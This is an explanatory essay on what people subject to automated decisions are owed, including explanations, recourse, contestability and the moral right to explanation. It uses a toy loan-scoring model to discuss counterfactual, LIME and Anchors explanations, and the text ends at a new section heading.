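# Explanation or the Ability to Challenge Values: What People Subject to Automated Decisions Are Owed

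## What is an automated decision system, and what does it mean to explain or challenge one?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, a decision about a person, called the *decision subject*. Lenders use these systems to approve or refuse loans, employers to rank job applicants, and public agencies to set benefits. For about a decade, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over what an institution owes the decision subject. The usual answer is an explanation, meaning an account of how or why the system reached its output. Critics reply that an explanation often does little for the decision subject, and that people need a way to question the values built into the system through choices about what to predict, which errors to accept and who counts as deserving.

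Some of these systems use no machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, separates three kinds of automation. In the first, programmers translate a rule that people wrote, such as the conditions for a benefit, into code. In the second, a learning algorithm imitates judgements that people made in the past, as when a school trains software on the marks its teachers gave to old essays. In the third, called predictive optimization, the decision maker picks an outcome of interest and an algorithm searches past records for whatever predicts it. Even the first kind can go badly wrong. The chapter describes an automated assessment for state-provided care in which the assessor recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee.

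They also reject a common defence of such software, that human decision makers are black boxes too. They point out that a single person rarely decided who got a loan, a job or a college place. Bureaucracies made those decisions under formal rules, often with a duty to give reasons and some chance to correct mistakes, and those protections can disappear when software takes over.

### From past cases to a decision

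Lending is a standard case of predictive optimization. Suppose a lender has records of several thousand past loans. Each record lists facts the lender knew when the borrower applied, here annual income and the number of missed payments on earlier debts, and whether the borrower later repaid (1 if so, 0 if not). The facts known at application are the *features*. Repayment is the *target variable*, the measurable quantity the lender wants to predict.

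A target variable often stands in for something that nobody can measure directly, such as being a good borrower. Pasquale (2025) notes in *Data Access and AI Explainability* that a lender might look for reliable customers or for profitable ones, and that these can be quite different people. Someone who takes a tiny loan and pays a lot of interest and late fees may earn the lender more than most applicants, even if she eventually defaults.

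Training means choosing the numbers in a formula so that its results fit the records. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the simple example of least squares, in which the algorithm picks the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the formula's results and the recorded 0s and 1s. The fitted formula is the *model*, and its result for a new applicant is a *score*. If the fit is good, the score approximates the share of borrowers with the same features who repay.

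Say that training gives this lender the following model:

score = 0.50 + 0.01 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.04 × missed payments

The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a *threshold*, the score at or above which it approves a loan. This lender sets the threshold at 0.80, based on how it weighs making a bad loan against turning away a good customer.

An applicant earns $32,000 a year and has missed one payment. Her score is 0.50 + 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.78, and the lender refuses her. The lender refuses every applicant with her record, though if the score is accurate, 78 of every 100 would have repaid.

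The formula is a toy model that gives anyone with no missed payments and an income above $50,000 a score above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Real models also use far more information. Pasquale describes a hypothetical lender with 500 data points on each of 100,000 people, including websites visited, food purchases, music playlists and arrests. Of these people, 80,000 had paid off their loans without trouble, 10,000 had paid late and 10,000 had defaulted. When the data show that an applicant named Alice visited a newspaper's website fifty times in one day, the firm deletes the figure as a probable browser glitch. Alice would have no reason to suspect that anyone had made this small judgement about her data. The toy model leaves out this kind of data cleaning but includes a target, some data, a set of weights and a threshold, and most of the dispute concerns those.

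### Four things the applicant might ask

**Why did the lender refuse me?** This is a request for an explanation. The lender could answer that the applicant's income added 0.32 to a base of 0.50, that her missed payment took off 0.04, and that the total of 0.78 fell short of the required 0.80. Or it could give a *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person who earned £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. At least two such statements are true for our applicant, and neither has a better claim to be *the* explanation. She would have scored 0.80 with an income of $34,000, and 0.82 with no missed payment.

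An explanation describes how a decision was reached, but does not by itself justify it. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision, or the rule behind it, is right or acceptable. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a justification tells people why a decision is good without necessarily telling them how it was reached. Conversely, the applicant can know that a missed payment lowered her score by 0.04 without knowing whether it should have.

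**What can I change?** Here she wants *recourse*, advice on what she could change to get a better decision next time. Counterfactual explanations often double as recourse, but only one of hers does, because she can try to earn another $2,000 a year but can't undo the missed payment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative, since the person assumes the decision was unproblematic and asks only how to do better under the same rule. The advice also depends on that rule staying the same. If the lender retrains its model before she returns, an income of $34,000 may no longer be enough.

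**Was this decision wrong?** An applicant who asks this is challenging one decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats such a challenge as the counterpart of recourse, one that starts from the presumption that the decision may be incorrect. The paper's definitions help separate several meanings of "incorrect". Here *x* stands for a person's true features and *p(x)* for the real share of people with those features who repay. The lender has neither, so it compares the model's estimate, based on the features on file, with its threshold. The decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches the one the lender would have made from *x* and *p(x)*. It is *normatively correct* if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

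The refusal could be wrong because the file is wrong. If the missed payment belonged to another customer with a similar name, her score should have been 0.82. The refusal could also be wrong because the model is wrong, if 83 in 100 people with her record repay and the estimate of 78 is too low. Either mistake makes the decision epistemically incorrect. If the file and the model are both right but she is one of the 78 who would have repaid, the decision is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. She will find this hard to prove because the lender never gave her the loan. "Normatively incorrect" here means only that the decision fails the lender's own principle of lending to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues do not ask whether that principle is a good one.

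**Is this a fair way to decide who gets a loan?** This question asks about the principle, so it challenges the system's values. An *embedded value* is a judgement, contained in a system's goal, data, measures or threshold, about what matters or whose interests count. The toy model has several. One missed payment weighs as much as $4,000 of annual income, whatever the reason for missing it. That rate came from fitting the model to repayment records. Nobody at the lender chose it, but somebody chose to base it on those records and not to ask why payments were missed. Somebody also chose to predict repayment rather than, say, how much good the loan would do, and to accept a 20 percent chance of default but not a 22 percent chance.

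A refusal can be epistemically and normatively correct and still be open to this objection. Barocas and colleagues warn against confusing an objection to a decision maker's goal with an objection to a poorly chosen stand-in for it, because a better stand-in doesn't fix a bad goal. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute a threshold on ethical grounds, but they set these disputes aside to focus on what the lender believes about the applicant. Huang and Grote also separate questions about the whole system from challenges to one decision, partly because different people have to do the work. An applicant must find the error in her own case, whereas in their view developers and institutions must show that the model is reliable.

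*Contestability* is the ability to challenge a decision or a system and have the challenge considered. Writers differ on how much it covers. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as giving a person information she can use to demand that an institution revoke a decision about her. They contrast this with a broader definition by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in which contestability also protects people against illegitimate and unjust systems. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders in the United States, lists three possible targets: an algorithm's output, a decision that someone makes using the output, and the system as a whole. For the applicant, these are the 0.78, the refusal and the scoring rule. A procedure that lets her dispute the 0.78 may give her no way to dispute the rule, so calling a system "contestable" tells readers little unless they know what can be challenged.

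### Why the rule may be hard to see

All four requests are harder to pursue when the decision subject cannot see how the system works. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity in a 2016 article, which *Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020) draws on. Each source calls for a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to explanation. The lender could print its formula on the refusal letter but chooses not to. According to Wachter and colleagues, companies usually withhold this information to protect trade secrets, to respect the privacy of other people in the data, and to stop applicants from gaming the system. A court or legislature could remove this obstacle by requiring disclosure.

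Lack of technical training is a different obstacle. An applicant who cannot read the formula in her letter needs a plain-language version or someone to explain it to her. A consumer adviser could explain a two-feature rule in about a minute.

An adviser may also be unable to understand a complex model. The internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interdependent values, and even a specialist with full access to the code and data may be unable to follow how they combine in a given case. This is the main reason researchers build methods for *post hoc explanation*, in which a separate procedure produces an account of the model's behaviour after the model has given its output. Many of these methods fit a simpler model around one decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares these simpler models to scientific models, which are useful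 within a limited range and misleading outside it. The paper adds that an account of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable.

The toy lender's rule is so simple that an applicant with the formula and a friend who can read it could understand the whole model. She could still ask whether it is a fair way to decide who gets a loan.

### Two claims

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed that explanations should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change. These three aims match the applicant's first three requests. They do not include challenging the system's values, and much of the critics' complaint starts from that omission. The critics' position combines two claims, which need separate tests because a person could accept either and reject the other.

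The claim about need is that people affected by a decision often need something other than an explanation. The loan applicant may just want the loan, in which case a corrected file or a quick review by a loan officer would help her more than an account of the arithmetic. Mittelstadt and colleagues give two examples of what may concern a decision subject, "Am I being treated fairly?" and "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" Neither question is about how the model works. But the three researchers offer these as illustrations, not as findings about what people ask after a refusal. The claim is also partly about how often people need something else, and only evidence from people who have been through such decisions can settle that part.

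The claim about values is that the ability to challenge embedded values is what matters. Kluttz and colleagues come close to holding both claims, arguing that calls for explainability fall short and that regulators should push for contestable design instead. Their argument is about professionals who use these tools, chiefly lawyers who sort litigation documents with predictive software. A lawyer who can question and correct such a tool as she works has a kind of control over it that a refused borrower does not have over a lender's model, so the argument needs considerable further support before it applies to borrowers.

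Other writers think the contrast between explanation and challenge is false. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and report that the submissions present explanation as a necessary step towards contesting a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study on European data protection law, also treats understanding how the model works, and why it gave this result, as a precondition. If that is right, everyone who needs to challenge a decision needs an explanation first, and the claim about need fails for exactly the people the critics most want to help. Huang and Grote leave some room for doubt, because they ask for information rather than explanation. They argue that a figure for how uncertain the model was about a person can help her get the decision overturned, even though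 it explains nothing.

The explanation an applicant needs depends on what she wants to challenge. Suppose she missed her payment while she was in hospital and believes that such lapses should not count. To object, she has to know that missed payments count, and an explanation of her refusal would tell her. Suppose instead she thinks that the lender is wrong to look only at repayment, or that the 0.80 threshold is too cautious. An itemised account of her 0.78 would be little help with either objection. She needs to know the target and how the lender arrived at the threshold. Both are the same for every applicant, and the lender could publish them without explaining any single decision. Defenders of explanation can reply that publishing this information is also a form of explanation, of the system rather than of her case. On that reading, some of what the critics offer as an alternative to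 explanation is a demand to explain the system instead.

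## Do people have a moral right to an explanation?

A moral right to an explanation would bind a lender or a benefits agency even if no law required them to give one. Kate Vredenburgh gives the standard defence of such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may do, and holds that a proposed right must pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose a tolerable burden, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.

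### The interest in informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh has in mind an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which combines three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to put one's interests and values to decision makers, for instance while they are drafting a rule. *Agency* is the ability to plan around existing rules, as people do when they spend years gaining the qualifications for a job. *Accountability* is the ability to make decision makers answer for mistakes and unfair treatment. A borrower who is refused a loan exercises agency when she asks what she can change, and accountability when she says the lender misread her file. Representation would give her a say in the scoring rule.

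Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these abilities. The state arrests and executes him without telling him the charge or the rules. He could not have avoided arrest by obeying laws he did not know, and he cannot show that he is innocent. Vredenburgh's real example is Washington, D.C., which set out in 2009 to improve its schools and used a complex proprietary model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. A colleague, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

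For Vredenburgh, the interest becomes weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others, and no single office knows everything about how the rules work. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, or if it distributes goods that matter so much for justice that staying away is not a real option, so a private lender can qualify. She argues that because people cannot simply leave such an institution, it is legitimate and fair only if they can follow its rules and correct its mistakes. She compares this with the common view that the state may punish only people who had a chance to comply.

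The argument does not depend on the use of software. Vredenburgh also applies the right to agencies staffed entirely by people, which can leave a claimant as lost as Josef K.

### What institutions would have to explain

Vredenburgh requires two kinds of explanation. The first, a *rule-based normative explanation*, states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. People need it for representation and accountability. Her model is the American notice and comment procedure, in which a federal agency announces a proposed rule, gives its reasons and invites responses. Without the reasons, most people would have little idea how to answer a question such as whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally.

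A *rule-based causal explanation* serves agency. It states the rule and what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, such as loan repayment. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from counterfactual explanations, which concern only the model.

The toy lender would have to tell its applicant that it approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80 percent, why it considers that a good test, and what generally helps people to repay. It would not have to break down how it calculated her estimate of 0.78. But it may not know what helps people to repay. Its formula reflects the fact that past borrowers with higher incomes repaid more often, which doesn't establish that raising someone's income makes her more likely to repay. Vredenburgh accepts that finding the causes takes social science and thinks the burden is bearable, though a small lender might disagree.

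Vredenburgh answers the objection that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation, by arguing that most people lack legal help. Kyle Behm had such help. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint knowing little more than that a personality test had scored his son "red". An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a stand-in for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She needs to know the employer's reason for using the score before she can dispute that reason.

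Vredenburgh asks for part of what the critics of explanation want. The reasons for a lending rule include the reasons for its target and its threshold, so an institution that explained its rule would have to disclose some of the values embedded in it and argue for them. It would not have to change those values or offer reasons that every citizen should find acceptable, a more demanding standard that Vredenburgh sets aside. She also says that people refused benefits by an agency need an explanation to know whether to appeal, and an appeals process to get the refusal overturned.

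### The cost

The cost test produces a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out factors that matter, while a detailed one may be useful only to experts. Institutions could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but they would then have to collect a lot of data about people and document the smallest steps of every decision.

In response, Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free experts and advocates to help them use it. She points to an Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments. The system treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once awareness campaigns had publicized the method, people could correct their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

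The experts would do what caseworkers used to do. After an Indiana pilot program automated decisions about welfare eligibility, claimants got notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which paper or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also spot a pattern that no single claimant could. Relying on experts partly answers an objection that Huang and Grote report: most people lack the statistical training and knowledge of the field needed to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly.

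Vredenburgh thinks the explanation people are owed depends on what is at stake. The right does not apply when little is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes important benefits, vaguer explanations may be enough if everyone is equally well placed to use them.

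### Can anyone supply the reasons?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that the benefits of a right must justify its burdens, and argues that automated systems can hardly serve the purposes for which people want explanations, such as checking decisions for fairness, protecting their autonomy and judging whether a system harms society. Taylor's working account is that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying a *difference maker*, a factor without which the event would not have happened, but this is often not enough. Suppose a mortgage applicant learns that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. Loan history might count because it indicates how responsibly someone uses credit, or only because it correlates with affluence, which is arguably a less fair basis for a decision. She cannot work out which reason applies from the difference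 maker alone, so she also needs to know why loan history counts.

Taylor doubts that such explanations are available. It is an open question whether anyone can reliably identify the difference makers in complex systems. Software also has no reasons of its own, and she thinks asking it for them is as misguided as asking a cloud to explain why it rained. The right would also expose banks, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers or actuaries. Taylor grants that the added scrutiny is not an objection in itself, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong.

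The point about reasons is a weaker objection to Vredenburgh's proposal than it first appears. The toy lender's formula has no reasons, but the people who chose repayment as the target and 0.80 as the threshold presumably had reasons, and she asks for those. *Justifiability and AI*, a 2026 article, similarly argues that a justification needs only reasons that count in favour of a decision, not the motives that produced it. Taylor considers whether a system could have its institution's reasons by proxy, and answers that institutions usually keep these hidden too. That reply is weak because a right to explanation could require institutions to disclose them.

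Her objection is much stronger where nobody chose the factor. If a learning algorithm gave weight to loan history, the only reason the lender can honestly give may be that loan history predicted repayment. The lender may never have investigated whether it did so by picking out responsible people or affluent ones.

Taylor's alternative is to judge automated systems by their outcomes. In her view, if a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, that is reason enough to act, whatever the reasons behind its decisions. She compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which starts from what women face rather than what misogynists think. The approach suits harms that appear across many people, but it offers little to a loan applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, since the lender's overall results could still be excellent. Taylor says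 it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy, and that a developed proposal would have to show this. People would also have to agree on which outcomes are bad, so the dispute about values would shift to that question.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power needs public reasons, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure the good at stake. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to ground a right.

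Even if people rarely need an explanation to get a wrong decision corrected, that alone does not settle whether they have a right to one. Few defendants may be innocent people whom only a lawyer could save, but that would be a poor argument against giving every defendant a lawyer, because nobody can pick out those few in advance. Nobody can pick out the people whom only an explanation would help either, since they do not yet know that the decision was wrong. Rarity is a stronger argument against a right to an explanation when the stakes are lower and other safeguards are better. For example, if a lender let applicants inspect their files and had a second person review each refusal, there would be fewer errors left for explanations to reveal.

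### Human decisions are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems too. They suspect a double standard, and worry that people expect unrealistic transparency from automated systems because they overestimate how transparent human decision makers can be. A loan officer can always give a reason for refusing a loan, but she may have come up with it afterwards. The argument is that if we accept such a reason from her, we should accept one from software.

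In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI systems, because the hidden processes behind human decisions are relatively stable and similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so their discrimination may take new forms and be harder to detect. This argument is only partly convincing for lending. Loan officers' hunches vary a good deal, whereas the toy formula treats everyone with the same record alike. But a flaw in the formula affects every applicant, while one prejudiced officer affects only the people she deals with.

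Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithmic decisions need to be more transparent than human ones. Vredenburgh doesn't need a double standard, because she asks institutions for their rules and the reasons behind them, which a bank can supply without knowing what an officer was thinking. She claims only that the requirements for software should be *at least* as strict as those for people. Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in science policy, but this would apply to Vredenburgh only if she exempted human institutions from her requirements.

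### A duty to consider the person

Perhaps the wrong done by an opaque system lies in how the decision maker reaches a decision, rather than in a failure to explain it. Looking beyond transparency and explanation, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision makers owe people *duties of consideration*, some epistemic and some practical, and that breaches of these duties weigh heavily against using opaque systems. They discuss the epistemic duties in terms of accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence, and they connect the practical duties with the rule that turns evidence into a decision.

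Suppose again that the loan applicant missed her payment because she was in hospital. The lender's form has no place for this, so the lender never considers it. Printing the formula on her refusal letter would explain the decision completely but would not address her complaint. The lender could address it by asking applicants why they missed payments and taking the answers into account, even if it explained nothing afterwards. Opacity would still matter, because a lender that can't tell which facts affect its model's decisions can't be confident that it considered the right things.

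A duty of this kind addresses the critics' concern more directly than a right to explanation does, because it applies to the rule itself. It also avoids much of Taylor's difficulty, since it does not depend on extracting reasons from software. Its weakness is that a person can rarely tell whether the institution fulfilled it. She would need information from the lender, or an auditor with access to its methods.

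### Do explanations make decisions better or worse?

Vredenburgh's argument starts from what people need to stand up for themselves. Some philosophers reply that accurate decisions matter more. Alex London, for example, argues that medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work, and that choosing explainable tools over more accurate ones could harm patients. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, responds that even if only outcomes matter, the accuracy of a model is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

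Buijsman draws on experiments to show that an accurate AI system does not always lead its users to accurate decisions. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the answer of an AI system that was right 86 percent of the time and let them reconsider. With this help they were right 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for a group without it. When they disagreed with the system, they stuck to their own answer 72 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 percent accurate, and put in less effort.

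These experiments are good evidence against looking only at a model's accuracy, but much weaker evidence for explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods brought little or no improvement in several studies. He thinks this is because the methods didn't make the systems understandable, since participants got no better at predicting what the systems would do. If so, the studies didn't really test the effect of understanding. In a few other studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were designed to make the AI's answers easier to check. When Spatola had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot, those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and they kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

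Buijsman also argues that explanations help correct mistakes. Like others who treat explanation as a step towards challenge, Buijsman holds that people need it to dispute the reasoning behind a decision, and adds that developers may be able to fix a system more precisely if they know why it went wrong. This argument applies to the toy lender, whose software refuses people automatically, whereas the experiments concern people who decide with a system's advice. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results than an explainable one, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

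The practical proposal is to keep opaque systems out of decisions that need explaining. Buijsman describes a health insurer that lets software approve claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help. A person can then explain every rejection. A lender could do the same with the applicant who scored 0.78, but it would have to pay for the staff, and the double-standard objection would apply again because the loan officer's explanation might be a rationalisation too.

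Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz reach a less favourable conclusion about explanation in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. In open-ended settings, where decision makers must discover the criteria and cannot set them in advance, they find that both requirements conflict with accuracy in human decisions, with a parallel in AI systems. Since demanding thick explanations would make decisions systematically worse, they conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to them. Where institutions do owe such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

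The conflict could arise in hiring for a creative job. A panel that had to give checkable reasons for every choice might rely on degrees and years of experience, and stop using judgements about promise that are often right but hard to verify. A benefits agency that applies published conditions does not have this problem. Lending is harder to classify, because the lender sets its goal but uses an algorithm to find what predicts it.

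Vredenburgh would let institutions decide with a complex model and explain with simpler rules. This would address the concern about accuracy, but the explanation may no longer be reliable. She accepts that some processes may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and would rule out some opaque procedures where the stakes are high. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Those studies are evidence about how often the conflict arises with existing models, but they don't settle whether it arises in the kind of setting Cordasco and Véliz describe. Even where a model does lose accuracy, the recruiters' results suggest that people's decisions with it need not get worse.

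### How much of a right is left

Given these objections, people do not have a general right to a detailed account of every automated decision. Vredenburgh does not defend such a right, and in some systems nobody could honour it without inventing reasons or giving up accuracy.

A right to know the rule and the institution's reasons for it is much easier to defend, at least where the stakes are high and people cannot go elsewhere. The case is strongest for benefits and penalties, because the agency has to set the conditions anyway and publishing them does not make its decisions less accurate. The same is true of a lender's target and threshold. The case for also explaining an individual refusal depends on whether something else, such as access to the file or a fresh review, would catch the same mistakes. In open-ended hiring, self-advocacy is a weaker basis for a claim, and an applicant may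 do better to appeal to fairness or the law.

The duty of consideration covers more cases than any of these rights, because an institution can breach it even when an explanation is impossible or has already been given in full. For example, the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital could invoke this duty against a lender that had already told her everything about its formula.

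## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Vredenburgh wants explanations partly because people need them to hold institutions accountable for mistakes. An explanation can serve this purpose only if it helps people find the mistakes. When a complex model makes the decision, the explanation usually comes from a post hoc method. Three of the best known are counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors.

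### How the three methods work

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by trying altered versions of the applicant's file. It keeps those that change the model's decision and reports the one closest to the original. For the toy lender's applicant, either an income of $34,000 or a record with no missed payments would have got her the loan, so the program could report either change.

Suppose the missed payment on her file belongs to another customer. Only the second counterfactual then helps her, because it shows that she would have got the loan without a missed payment that she knows isn't hers. The first shows only that she would have got it with a higher income. Which one she receives depends on how the program measures closeness. Suppose it divides each change by the amount that feature typically varies among applicants, which is $20,000 for income and one for missed payments. The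 income change then counts as 0.1 and the payment change as 1, so the program reports the income change.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person. It invents many applicants who resemble her, runs the model on each, and looks for the formula that best reproduces the scores, with more weight on the closest matches. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula *g* that minimizes

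sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for complexity

where *z* is an invented applicant, *f(z)* is the model's score for that applicant, *g(z)* is the formula's score, and π(z) is a weight that grows as *z* gets closer to the real applicant. The explanation consists of the numbers in *g*, which indicate how much each feature raised or lowered the score.

For the toy lender, LIME would recover the original 0.01 and −0.04. Suppose the lender switches to a model in which extra income raises the score up to $40,000 and makes no difference above that. LIME would give income a positive weight for an applicant on $32,000 and zero weight for one on $50,000. Each weight is accurate for applicants close to that one but not for the model as a whole. If LIME drew its invented applicants from too wide a range, it would produce a weight that is wrong for both.

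Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to settle the decision. The program fixes some of the applicant's features, varies the others, and counts how often the decision stays the same. Suppose it fixes her one missed payment and spreads the invented incomes evenly between $28,000 and $36,000. The lender refuses everyone below $34,000, which is 75 percent of them. Adding the condition that income is below $34,000 raises the share refused to 100 percent. The explanation is that one missed payment and an income below $34,000 are together enough for a refusal.

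### An error somewhere nearby

None of these outputs directly identifies a mistake. The usual hope, as Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas explained, is that people will notice a mistake when an explanation conflicts with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea and found that such a conflict is weak evidence of a mistake even if the intuition is correct.

They trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit cases and found an applicant whom it refused 1,344 in credit but would have approved for 1,382. LIME's explanation also indicated that asking for more improved the applicant's score. It seems absurd that asking for an extra 38 should help, and the model probably has a flaw. But the refusal may still be right, because the applicant could be a bad risk at either amount. In that case, the mistake would be approving the larger one. The model was also poor. It was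 right about 68 percent of the time, while a lender that approved everyone in this dataset would be right about 70 percent of the time.

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the belief that very similar people should get the same decision. A LIME explanation can conflict with the belief that a higher income, say, should never count against anyone, and an anchor with the belief that certain facts are enough to settle a case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, a conflict with a correct intuition establishes an error somewhere in the neighbourhood of the person's case. Their counterexamples show that it establishes no more than that.

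The counterexamples use an artificial model with one feature, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. A person's true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the lender wants to approve people whose chance is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for everyone else, so it rises to 1 and then falls. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. She learns that at 0.26 she would have got 0.52 and been approved, and she complains that so small a difference shouldn't matter. She is right that the model makes a mistake, but the mistake is approving people at 0.26, not refusing her. Another applicant, at 0.6, learns from LIME that a higher *x* would have lowered her estimate, even though a higher *x* means a better chance of repaying. Her estimate of 0.8 is wrong, but the model was right to approve her, and it makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of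 her.

Intuitions can also be wrong. The belief that similar people should get the same decision is wrong near any threshold, because even a perfect model must approve someone who just reaches it and refuse someone who just misses it. Our applicant is near the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank the possible complaints by strength. The strongest is that the lender's actual decision is normatively incorrect, and the next strongest is that it is epistemically incorrect.

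| What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|
| The decision misjudges the person, who would in fact have repaid | Relevant evidence that the model never considered |
| The decision differs from the one that her true features warrant | A correction to her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
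| The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar to her | LIME weights that clash with a correct intuition |

A complaint from the bottom two rows gives the lender little reason to reverse its decision, because nearly every model makes errors somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues accept, however, that such a complaint can be a starting point for a challenge.

### Evidence about the person's own case

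The top two rows require other evidence. The first kind is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that several equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many choices when they train a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Suppose the toy lender could just as easily have ended up with this formula, which fits its past loans equally well:

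score = 0.48 + 0.011 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.03 × missed payments

This gives our applicant 0.802, and she gets the loan. Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and four approve her while six refuse her. If she ought to get the loan, six are wrong, and if she ought not to, four are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her.

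Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can justify a reversal, provided that her file is accurate and the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. The figure shows that luck played a part in the refusal, which seems a better reason to review her case than to approve it automatically. It is not the chance that the refusal is wrong, because the lender may have picked one of six models that got her case right.

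The second kind of evidence is an incorrect feature value. The applicant needs to see her file and learn what the model would do with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *what-if* access and would let people try a limited set of alternative inputs. If she proves that the missed payment isn't hers and the model approves the corrected file, the lender can refuse her only by doubting the model it relies on.

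The better of her two counterfactuals already gave her nearly this information. It showed her which record was on her file and how the decision would change without that record, and she proved the record wrong. So the negative result about explanations applies to people who have only their intuitions about how a model should behave. A counterfactual can be much more useful to someone who knows that a fact on file is false, if she happens to receive the right one.

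The third kind is *overruling evidence*, meaning relevant facts that the model doesn't use. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she might produce early drafts or the version history. Our applicant might show that she missed her payment because she was in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence doesn't increase errors on average, as long as the decision maker uses all of it as well as possible. But the toy lender has no data on borrowers who were in hospital, so it can't calculate a new score. The applicant has to persuade someone that her explanation is worth at least the missing 0.02, and they will probably end up negotiating.

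An applicant can use this evidence only to hold the lender to its own principle, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the decision maker's norms. They acknowledge that an epistemically correct decision is a doubtful standard if the data reflect discrimination, and that a borrower and a lender may want different things. None of the three helps an applicant who objects to the 0.80 threshold or to repayment as the target.

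### Discrimination, bad generalization and data errors

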